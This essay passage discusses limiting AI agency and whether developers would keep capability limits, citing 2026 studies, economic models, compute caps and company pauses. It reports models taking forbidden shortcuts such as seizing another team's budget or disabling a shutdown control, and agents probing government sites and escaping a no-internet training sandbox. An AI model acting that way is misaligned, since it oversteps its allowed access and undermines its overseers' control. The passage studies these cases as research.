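Newer studies test whether agents know when to stop. *Judged Useless, Queried Anyway* (2026) gave agents an information source that sometimes kept failing. The agents, mainly small models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, rarely used their own judgements of the evidence to decide when to stop searching. Telling them they could answer without evidence made one model, Qwen3-8B, stop earlier but not more sensibly. When the source would have recovered after three failures, Qwen3-8B answered before getting any real result on 55 per cent of questions. None of the models did as well with extra information as with a stopping rule that the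 software enforced, so for weak models it seems better to put the limit in the harness than in the prompt.

The strongest model in these studies, GPT-6 Astra, stopped much more sensibly. In *Compiled Agency* (2026), ten models wrote programs to play games such as *StarCraft II* and could decide for themselves when they had finished. Agents that saw evidence of success stopped earlier than those that didn't, usually after some more polishing. Seven of the other nine models typically ended by retesting a program they hadn't changed, mostly under conditions they had already tried. Astra solved the task quickly, confirmed the result and stopped. It never stopped after a failed check, and it won all 19 of its final games. This is evidence that a highly capable agent can stop when its job is done, at least when success is easy to verify and carrying on would gain it nothing.

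An agent with a limited goal is more likely to break rules when it can't reach the goal by permitted means. *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026) tested ten models on seven realistic office tasks, each with an official procedure and a shortcut such as taking another team's budget or disabling a shutdown control. The models took the shortcut in 86 of 1,680 runs, or 5.1 per cent. Two Gemini models accounted for 57 of the 86, and Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took it. Telling the models that the task was critical made no difference, but blocking the official route raised the rate from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. When the shortcut was allowed, the models took it less often if it was no longer useful, which suggests that they took it partly because it was useful.

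In one of the blocked tasks, safe savings left a team 500 credits short. GLM-5.1 took the credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out afterwards. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the job unfinished, as an agent with a properly limited goal should, even though it had not been given a quantilizer or an impact penalty. But the tasks were short, had no live users or irreversible consequences, and gave the models little to gain by seeking more power than the job required.

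## Whether developers would keep to a limit

Even if engineers find good ways to limit what an AI system knows, does or aims for, its developer can remove those limits later, and competitors may never adopt them. Most designs for limited AI leave the important decisions to people, so whether a developer keeps such a limit depends a good deal on how much it would gain by letting the AI make those decisions.

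### Why agents tend to beat tools

*Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs*, an essay by the independent researcher Gwern, is the best-known argument that developers won't stop at tool AIs. A tool AI only predicts, classifies or advises, and people approve and carry out every action. Gwern argues that agents will outcompete t ​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​​ool AIs because they are more useful and learn better.

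Agents are more useful than systems that only give advice because people usually want a result. Having a person approve each step also slows the process, and as the AI improves, a firm gains more by removing that person. Suppose a trading decision takes one second of computing and one second of human checking. If the computer becomes 100 times faster, the decision still takes 1.01 seconds with the person, but would take 0.01 seconds without them.

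The person's contribution can also shrink until it is harmful. In "advanced chess", where people play with the help of chess programs, grandmasters at first chose most moves themselves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, players mostly chose among the program's suggestions, and from about 2007 human mistakes, some as trivial as a misplaced click, increasingly decided games. Chess favours Gwern's argument, though, because the worst outcome is a lost game. A supervisor who makes the average decision slightly worse may still be worth having if she stops a rare disastrous one.

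A less familiar argument is that a system that chooses its own data can learn much more from each example. Suppose a laboratory knows that a material melts somewhere between 0 and 1,000 degrees and wants to find the melting point to within a degree. Testing at random temperatures might take around a thousand tests. A system that uses each result to pick the next temperature can test at 500, then at 250 or 750, and finish in about ten. Gwern gives many similar cases, including systems that choose how long to compute or which outside sources to consult. AlphaGo first learned to predict human players' moves, then went from professional to superhuman level by playing against itself.

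This shows that a strong system will probably make many choices while it learns. It doesn't show that the system needs freedom to act in the world, because Gwern counts almost any choice as agency, even choosing which part of an image to examine closely. AlphaGo, for example, explored on a simulated board. The laboratory could have a technician approve each test its system requests, which would be slower but would keep nearly all of the saving.

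The computer scientist Boaz Barak accepts that agents have economic advantages and that developers will build them. In *GPT as an "Intelligence Forklift"* (2023), he argues that most of an agent's intelligence can come from a part that is not an agent. He compares a language model that predicts text to a forklift, which has no plans of its own but lets its driver lift more than a champion weightlifter. The model gets its ability from trillions of small predictions on existing data, and no system could take that many actions in the world and wait for the result of each one. He estimates that 99.9 per cent of the computation used to train GPT-3.5 went into the text predictor and the rest into making it a useful chatbot.

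That figure is out of date, since reasoning models such as o3 have had much more reinforcement learning. The general point may still hold, and it is a good answer to the claim that tools must be less intelligent. But it also makes a limit harder to keep. If a developer had spent $100 million on computation for a predictor, the last step would cost only about $100,000 by Barak's ratio. One commenter on his post points out that such predictors are very easy to turn into agents, and that competition gives people a reason to do it.

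### What stopping at tools might cost

Sytsma (2025), in *Quantifying AI’s Economic Potential*, estimates how much growth an economy would lose by keeping AI as a tool. The study, for the research organisation RAND, compares two imaginary futures between 2025 and 2045. In Tool World, AI helps people but never replaces them. In Agent World, AI agents can do people's jobs, and firms can get more agents by buying more computing power. With the study's standard value for the share of capital, output in the two worlds is

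Tool World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × H)^0.65

Agent World: Y = K^0.35 × (A × (H + ω × N))^0.65

- Y is the economy's output.
- K is physical capital, such as buildings and machines.
- A is the level of technology.
- H is the number of human workers.
- N is the number of AI agents.
- ω is the number of people whose work one agent can do, between 1 and 10.

Suppose 100 people work alongside 50 agents, each doing the work of two people. The effective workforce doubles, and output rises by about 57 per cent with the same capital and technology. Agents can also do research by themselves, which raises the level of technology, A. In Tool World, AI makes human researchers faster but can't replace them, so the size of the population still limits growth.

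Nobody knows the right values for most of the AI parameters, so Sytsma ran the model 1,000 times with values drawn at random from wide ranges. The number of agents that a unit of computing could support affected the result most, and it varied a thousandfold.

| | Economy without further AI | Tool World | Agent World |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 5.8% |
| Median growth per year | 1.8% | 2.0% | 4.6% |
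| Mean GDP in 2045, with Tool World as 1 | – | 1 | 3.55 |

Agent World grew faster than Tool World by an average of 3.8 percentage points a year (median 2.6). Its GDP in 2045 was on average about 3.6 times as large, but a few runs with explosive growth raise that average greatly. Compounding the two median growth rates over 20 years gives a ratio of only about 1.7. Tool World came out slightly ahead in about 2 per cent of runs, because the agents were inefficient and there was too little computing power to run many of them.

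These results assume that developers have solved alignment and can control their agents. Sytsma presents them as an upper bound on the benefits, not a forecast. The model also favours agents by treating them as perfect substitutes for people and leaving out unemployment and political resistance. Tools in Tool World also directly help only researchers, so a program that let a nurse see twice as many patients would add nothing to output in the model.

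Sytsma then estimates that, counting only the years to 2045, the safety of Tool World would have to be worth between 1.2 and 2.8 times the GDP of 2025 to make up for its slower growth. The lower figure applies to a society that strongly dislikes risk, because it gives less weight to the rare explosive runs that provide much of Agent World's advantage. This is a fairly low price for safety. If a catastrophe would cost as much as 100 years of output, avoiding a 3 per cent chance of one would justify staying in Tool World.

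A company would calculate differently, because it would receive some of the profits from faster growth but suffer only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. In this model's median case, enabling agents to start multiplying a year earlier is worth about 60 per cent of annual GDP, or roughly $1.4 trillion a month for the United States. Even a small share of that would give a company a strong reason not to wait.

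Stopping halfway may not be attractive either. In the model, growth improved only slightly when agents made up less than a quarter of all researchers, and the largest gains came when they made up more than 90 per cent. A country that had already accepted some of the risk would have a reason to continue. The model has only one economy, so it can't show what would happen if one country held back while another continued, but Sytsma notes that a country with agents could grow far faster than one without them.

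### Proposals to stop before AGI or superintelligence

Aguirre thinks people would lose little by building AI tools but not AGI. In *Engineering the future*, a chapter of *Keep the Future Human*, he argues that medicine and physics already have human experts, who could make rapid progress with powerful tools. He concedes that some cures would take longer to find and considers this a real loss. He still favors waiting, because people can build AGI later if they learn how to do it safely, but may not get a second chance if they rush.

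Aguirre's proposal is less restrictive than Sytsma's Tool World. He would rule out only systems that have all three of his properties, so a self-driving car could still replace a driver. He expects a great deal of job loss even without AGI. The RAND figures are therefore a poor estimate of what his plan would cost. According to Sytsma, the physicist Max Tegmark similarly believes that controllable tools could transform health care and economic development without the existential risks of AGI.

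Aguirre doesn't expect companies to stop on their own. In another chapter, *How to not build AGI*, he proposes legal limits on computation, measured in FLOP (single arithmetic operations).

| Rule | Total computation behind an AI system's output | Speed of a running system |
|---|---|---|
| The developer has to report it | 10^25 FLOP | 10^18 FLOP per second |
| Nobody may exceed it | 10^27 FLOP | 10^20 FLOP per second |

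About 1,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips reach the reporting speed, so reaching the maximum speed would take roughly 100,000. A system running at that speed would need nearly four months to perform the maximum total computation. Aguirre wrote in 2025 that this total was larger than any developer had yet used to train a system, and he would let regulators adjust it.

The chips could help enforce the limits. One company, ASML, makes the machines that etch the most advanced chips, and another, TSMC, manufactures the vast majority of the chips, so governments would need only a few firms to cooperate. Timing a chip's reply to a coded signal could show roughly where it is. If the reply arrives within a thousandth of a second, the chip must be within 150 kilometres of the sender, because nothing travels faster than light. Chips could also be built to connect only to others on an approved list, or to stop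 working when a licence expires. But Aguirre's plan depends on the United States and China each deciding that they don't want superintelligence, and then agreeing on how to check each other.

*A Narrow Path*, a plan from the campaign group ControlAI, is stricter. Aguirre describes it as a system of outright prohibitions, in which a single international body would carry out all frontier development. He endorses it but thinks it would take even more political will than his own plan.

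The Statement on Superintelligence of October 2025 is less restrictive. It came from the Future of Life Institute, which Aguirre and Tegmark helped found. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that this can be done safely and controllably, and strong public support. A company could sign it and still build AGI, as long as it stopped before superintelligence.

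Mustafa Suleyman, the head of Microsoft's AI division, wants to limit an AI system's domain and autonomy but not its skill. In November 2025 he proposed a "humanist superintelligence" that would be far better than people at particular problems, such as medical diagnosis, but would stay under human control and always serve human interests. Whether this counts as keeping to a limit depends on whether the limits on domain and autonomy hold as the system's skill increases.

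### What the largest developers are aiming for

OpenAI's charter states a mission of ensuring that AGI benefits everyone, and defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work" (Willison, 2026, *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause*). An assistant that left every decision to people would not meet that definition, however capable it was, so a tool could not fulfil OpenAI's goal.

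The other large developers describe their aims in different words. Google DeepMind says it is working towards AGI. Anthropic says its purpose is to help the world get safely through the transition to transformative AI. *Keep the Future Human* notes that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has pictured the result as a country of geniuses. Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, announced in 2025 that his company wanted to give everyone a "personal superintelligence".

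All four companies promise to develop AI responsibly, but none of their missions includes a level of skill at which the company would stop. A mission is not a binding plan, and a company can change how it pursues one. Still, a developer that adopted Aguirre's limit would have to give up, or at least postpone, something it has told its staff and investors it exists to do.

### AGI in a contract, general-purpose AI in law

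OpenAI and Microsoft tried for years to make a contract depend on AGI. Under a clause that Willison traces to Microsoft's first investment in 2019, Microsoft would have commercial rights to OpenAI's technology only until OpenAI achieved AGI. The definition of AGI in OpenAI's charter was too vague to establish when that had happened. According to press reports that Willison cites, the companies therefore agreed in 2023 that OpenAI would have achieved AGI once its systems could earn its earliest investors the maximum profits they were entitled to, about $100 billion.

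In October 2025, Microsoft (2025) announced that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any claim by OpenAI to have reached AGI. OpenAI would share its revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified such a claim. The new terms also allowed Microsoft to pursue AGI alone. If it used OpenAI's technology to do so before anyone had declared AGI, it had to keep its models below compute thresholds that were far above the size of the leading systems of the time. The contract therefore limited how large a system a company could build, though the limit was presumably meant to protect OpenAI's business.

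The companies changed the terms again in April 2026. OpenAI (2026) announced that its payments to Microsoft would continue until 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", up to a fixed total, and that Microsoft would keep a non-exclusive licence to its models until 2032. The announcement doesn't mention AGI. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in force, as does The Decoder's *OpenAI and Microsoft rewrite their deal*. About four months later, OpenAI's president linked GPT-6 Astra to the arrival of AGI. Under the old terms, that remark could have led to a costly dispute between the companies.

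The EU's AI Act avoids the problem by not using the term AGI. It regulates general-purpose AI models, which it defines as models that display significant generality, can competently perform a wide range of distinct tasks however the models are marketed, and can be built into many other systems. As a rough test, the European Commission's guidelines count a model as general-purpose if it was trained with more than 10^23 FLOP and can generate language, or turn text into images or video. The Act presumes that a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP poses a systemic risk, which gives its developer further duties, such as evaluating the model, reducing its risks and reporting serious incidents. The developer can dispute the presumption, and the Commission can also impose these duties on developers of models below 10^25 FLOP.

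These are thresholds for supervision, and a developer that accepts the duties may exceed the thresholds by any amount. Aguirre's hard limit is a hundred times the EU's threshold for systemic risk. He criticises the Act for not treating AGI or superintelligence as unacceptable, for restricting only what companies deploy in Europe, and for exempting military AI. The Act's definition also leaves out models that a developer uses only for research before putting them on the market. That exception matters because an unreleased model carried out the attack on Hugging Face.

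A threshold can still help regulators decide which models to examine. ICFG, a think tank, advises the EU's AI Office to evaluate the models with the largest compute budgets first when it is short of staff.

### How anyone could check

Computation is probably the easiest thing for an outsider to verify, because large amounts of it require expensive chips and a lot of electricity. But Aguirre acknowledges that it is only a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. He cites a study of image recognition in which the computation needed for a given level of performance fell by a factor of 2.5 each year. If that rate applied to frontier AI, a system that takes 10^27 FLOP to build today would take about 10^25 in five years, and a regulator would have to lower the limit a hundredfold to keep it equally strict.

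A developer might also get round the limit by distilling a large model into a small one and reporting only the small model's computation. *Keep the Future Human* tries to prevent this with an accounting rule, set out in an appendix. Developers would have to count every computation that could have affected an output, including the work of any AI that wrote the training data, unless a person has changed that data significantly. The rule is sensible, but to apply it a regulator would have to find out where all the data came from, which is hard now that the web contains a lot of text written by AI.

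Tests measure capability more directly, but they are much better at proving that a system has exceeded a limit than that it hasn't. Even an honest developer can report that a system is much weaker than it is, as happened with GPT-5.6 Sol's first ARC-AGI-3 scores. A developer that wanted a low score could get one even more easily, by training the model to do badly on the tests.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, has suggested a measure that lies between computation and tests. Exame's *Cientista-chefe da OpenAI propõe limite até IA ser mais segura* (2026) reports that he wants developers to agree on a common capability ceiling, and that one of his proposed measures is perplexity. A model's perplexity is low when it predicts the next token of a text well. OpenAI measured the logarithm of perplexity on a fixed sample of its own code:

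| Model or range | Logarithm of perplexity | Perplexity, if these are natural logarithms |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.99 | 2.7 |
| GPT-4 | 0.91 | 2.5 |
| Range where Pachocki thinks new abilities may appear | 0.68 to 0.70 | About 2 |

A perplexity of 2 means that the model is, on average, as uncertain as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. Pachocki doesn't know what the new abilities would be, and he isn't proposing this range as the ceiling. Perplexity takes little compute to measure and is hard to misreport if an inspector supplies the text. But developers train on different data, which makes comparisons difficult. Reinforcement learning or a better harness can also make a system far more capable without changing the perplexity that its developer measured after pretraining. Pachocki therefore recommends combining several measures.

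A model's declared purpose is very little evidence of what it can do. A company could sell a frontier model as a translation service without removing any of its other skills, which is presumably why the EU's definition ignores how a developer markets a model. Inspectors can check a purpose only if something enforces it, such as software that restricts which tools the system can use. They would also need to see how the company uses the model internally.

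No single measure could verify a limit on capability. A regulator could look at how much computation projects use to decide which ones to examine, and could test the resulting models to find out what they can do. To learn how a developer had trained a model and what it was using the model for, the regulator would need people inside the company.

### The pauses of 2026

Until 2026 there was little evidence of how the leading companies would behave when safety conflicted with speed. There is now much more, mostly from OpenAI.

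| Time in 2026 | What the company held back | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused part of its frontier training | It began releasing GPT-6 Astra in September |
| Late September | OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models | It resumed in October, without internet access for the models |
| Late September | OpenAI shelved the release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It released GPT-6.2 Astra on 17 November |
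| November | Anthropic postponed the pretraining of its next flagship model | It planned to start in January at the earliest |

The first pause followed the attack on Hugging Face. *OpenAI Is Slowing Down Its AI Training* (Heath, 2026) reports that OpenAI had also moved resources to safety. KQED's *OpenAI Pauses Training of Latest Models After Agents Probed Government Sites* describes the September pause as the second in three months. Press reports give different reasons for the September pause. Teknisk Ukeblad's *OpenAI stanser trening av de nyeste KI-modellene* links it to agents that went beyond their instructions on American government websites. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* links it to an agent that reached an outside chatbot during training, even though its environment was supposed to have no internet access.

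OpenAI used at least some of the time to find out what was wrong. It had left a few services connected for purposes such as logging, and other agents it set to attack those services found weaknesses in almost every one. It then cut off all internet access during training. This is a stricter limit on what the models can do while they learn, but it doesn't limit how capable they become.

The decision on GPT-6.1 Astra was probably more costly, because OpenAI had a finished product to sell. According to Exame, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that the model had done worse on safety tests. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) says the company held the model back because it needed more time to meet its standards. The company also says it now requires safety cases and stronger evidence of good behaviour throughout training, and admits that this slows its releases. OpenAI released GPT-6.2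 about seven weeks after the press reported that it had shelved GPT-6.1.

These episodes are good evidence that a leading company will accept delays of several weeks after a serious incident, and sometimes give up a release, but weak evidence that it would keep to a limit on capability. OpenAI never named a level of capability that its models would not exceed. It paused until it decided for itself that its safeguards were good enough. Teknisk Ukeblad reports that the company expects to need further pauses as the technology develops, which suggests that it sees them as a normal part of building more capable models.

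Withholding a model from the public does not limit its capability either. Exame's *Novas IAs já são poderosas demais para serem lançadas* (2026) summarises an Axios investigation that drew on more than two dozen people who knew about discussions inside AI companies. Staff at OpenAI and Anthropic said that some unreleased models were more capable than any before them and harder to control, and that some might never be released. The companies were discussing options that included keeping future models internal and halting the training of still more advanced ones. Neither had decided to take such steps for a whole generation of models, and Anthropic pointed out that a model kept inside the company still poses risks.

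Anthropic's delay is different because it didn't follow an accident. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026) reports that Amodei announced on 30 November that pretraining would start at least six weeks late so the company could improve the model's safeguards and alignment. Dozens of engineers had moved from capabilities to safety and security work, and more than 100 other employees were following. The announcement came eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, when one might have expected investors to want speed. However, smaller research projects continued, and Amodei said they would make up for part of the delay.

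Both companies now say that voluntary restraint is not enough or would work better if shared. Amodei wants federal law to require risk assessments before each new training run, outside testing that can block a release, and independent assessors inside the companies. Pachocki's ceiling would apply until developers could monitor their models better. A few hours after Amodei's announcement, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, proposed flexible limits on how much smarter than people a superintelligence could become.

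A company might want a rule that it wouldn't follow alone. Suppose two companies each earn 10 if both stay below a ceiling and 6 if both break it. If only one breaks it, that company earns 15 and the other earns 2. Each company earns more by breaking the ceiling, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither did. A fine of 6 for breaking the ceiling would make staying below it the better choice in either case. A company that broke it alone would keep 9 instead of 10, and if both broke it, each would keep nothing instead of the 2 it could have earned by staying below.

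The fine works only if somebody can tell when a company has exceeded the ceiling, and the available measures are not yet good enough to show this. For now, Anthropic's delay may provide better evidence than the earlier pauses of whether developers would keep to a limit. Amodei has said that the company will extend the delay if security hasn't improved enough by January. Anthropic would lose much more by extending it while a competitor trained a stronger model than any developer has lost by pausing so far.
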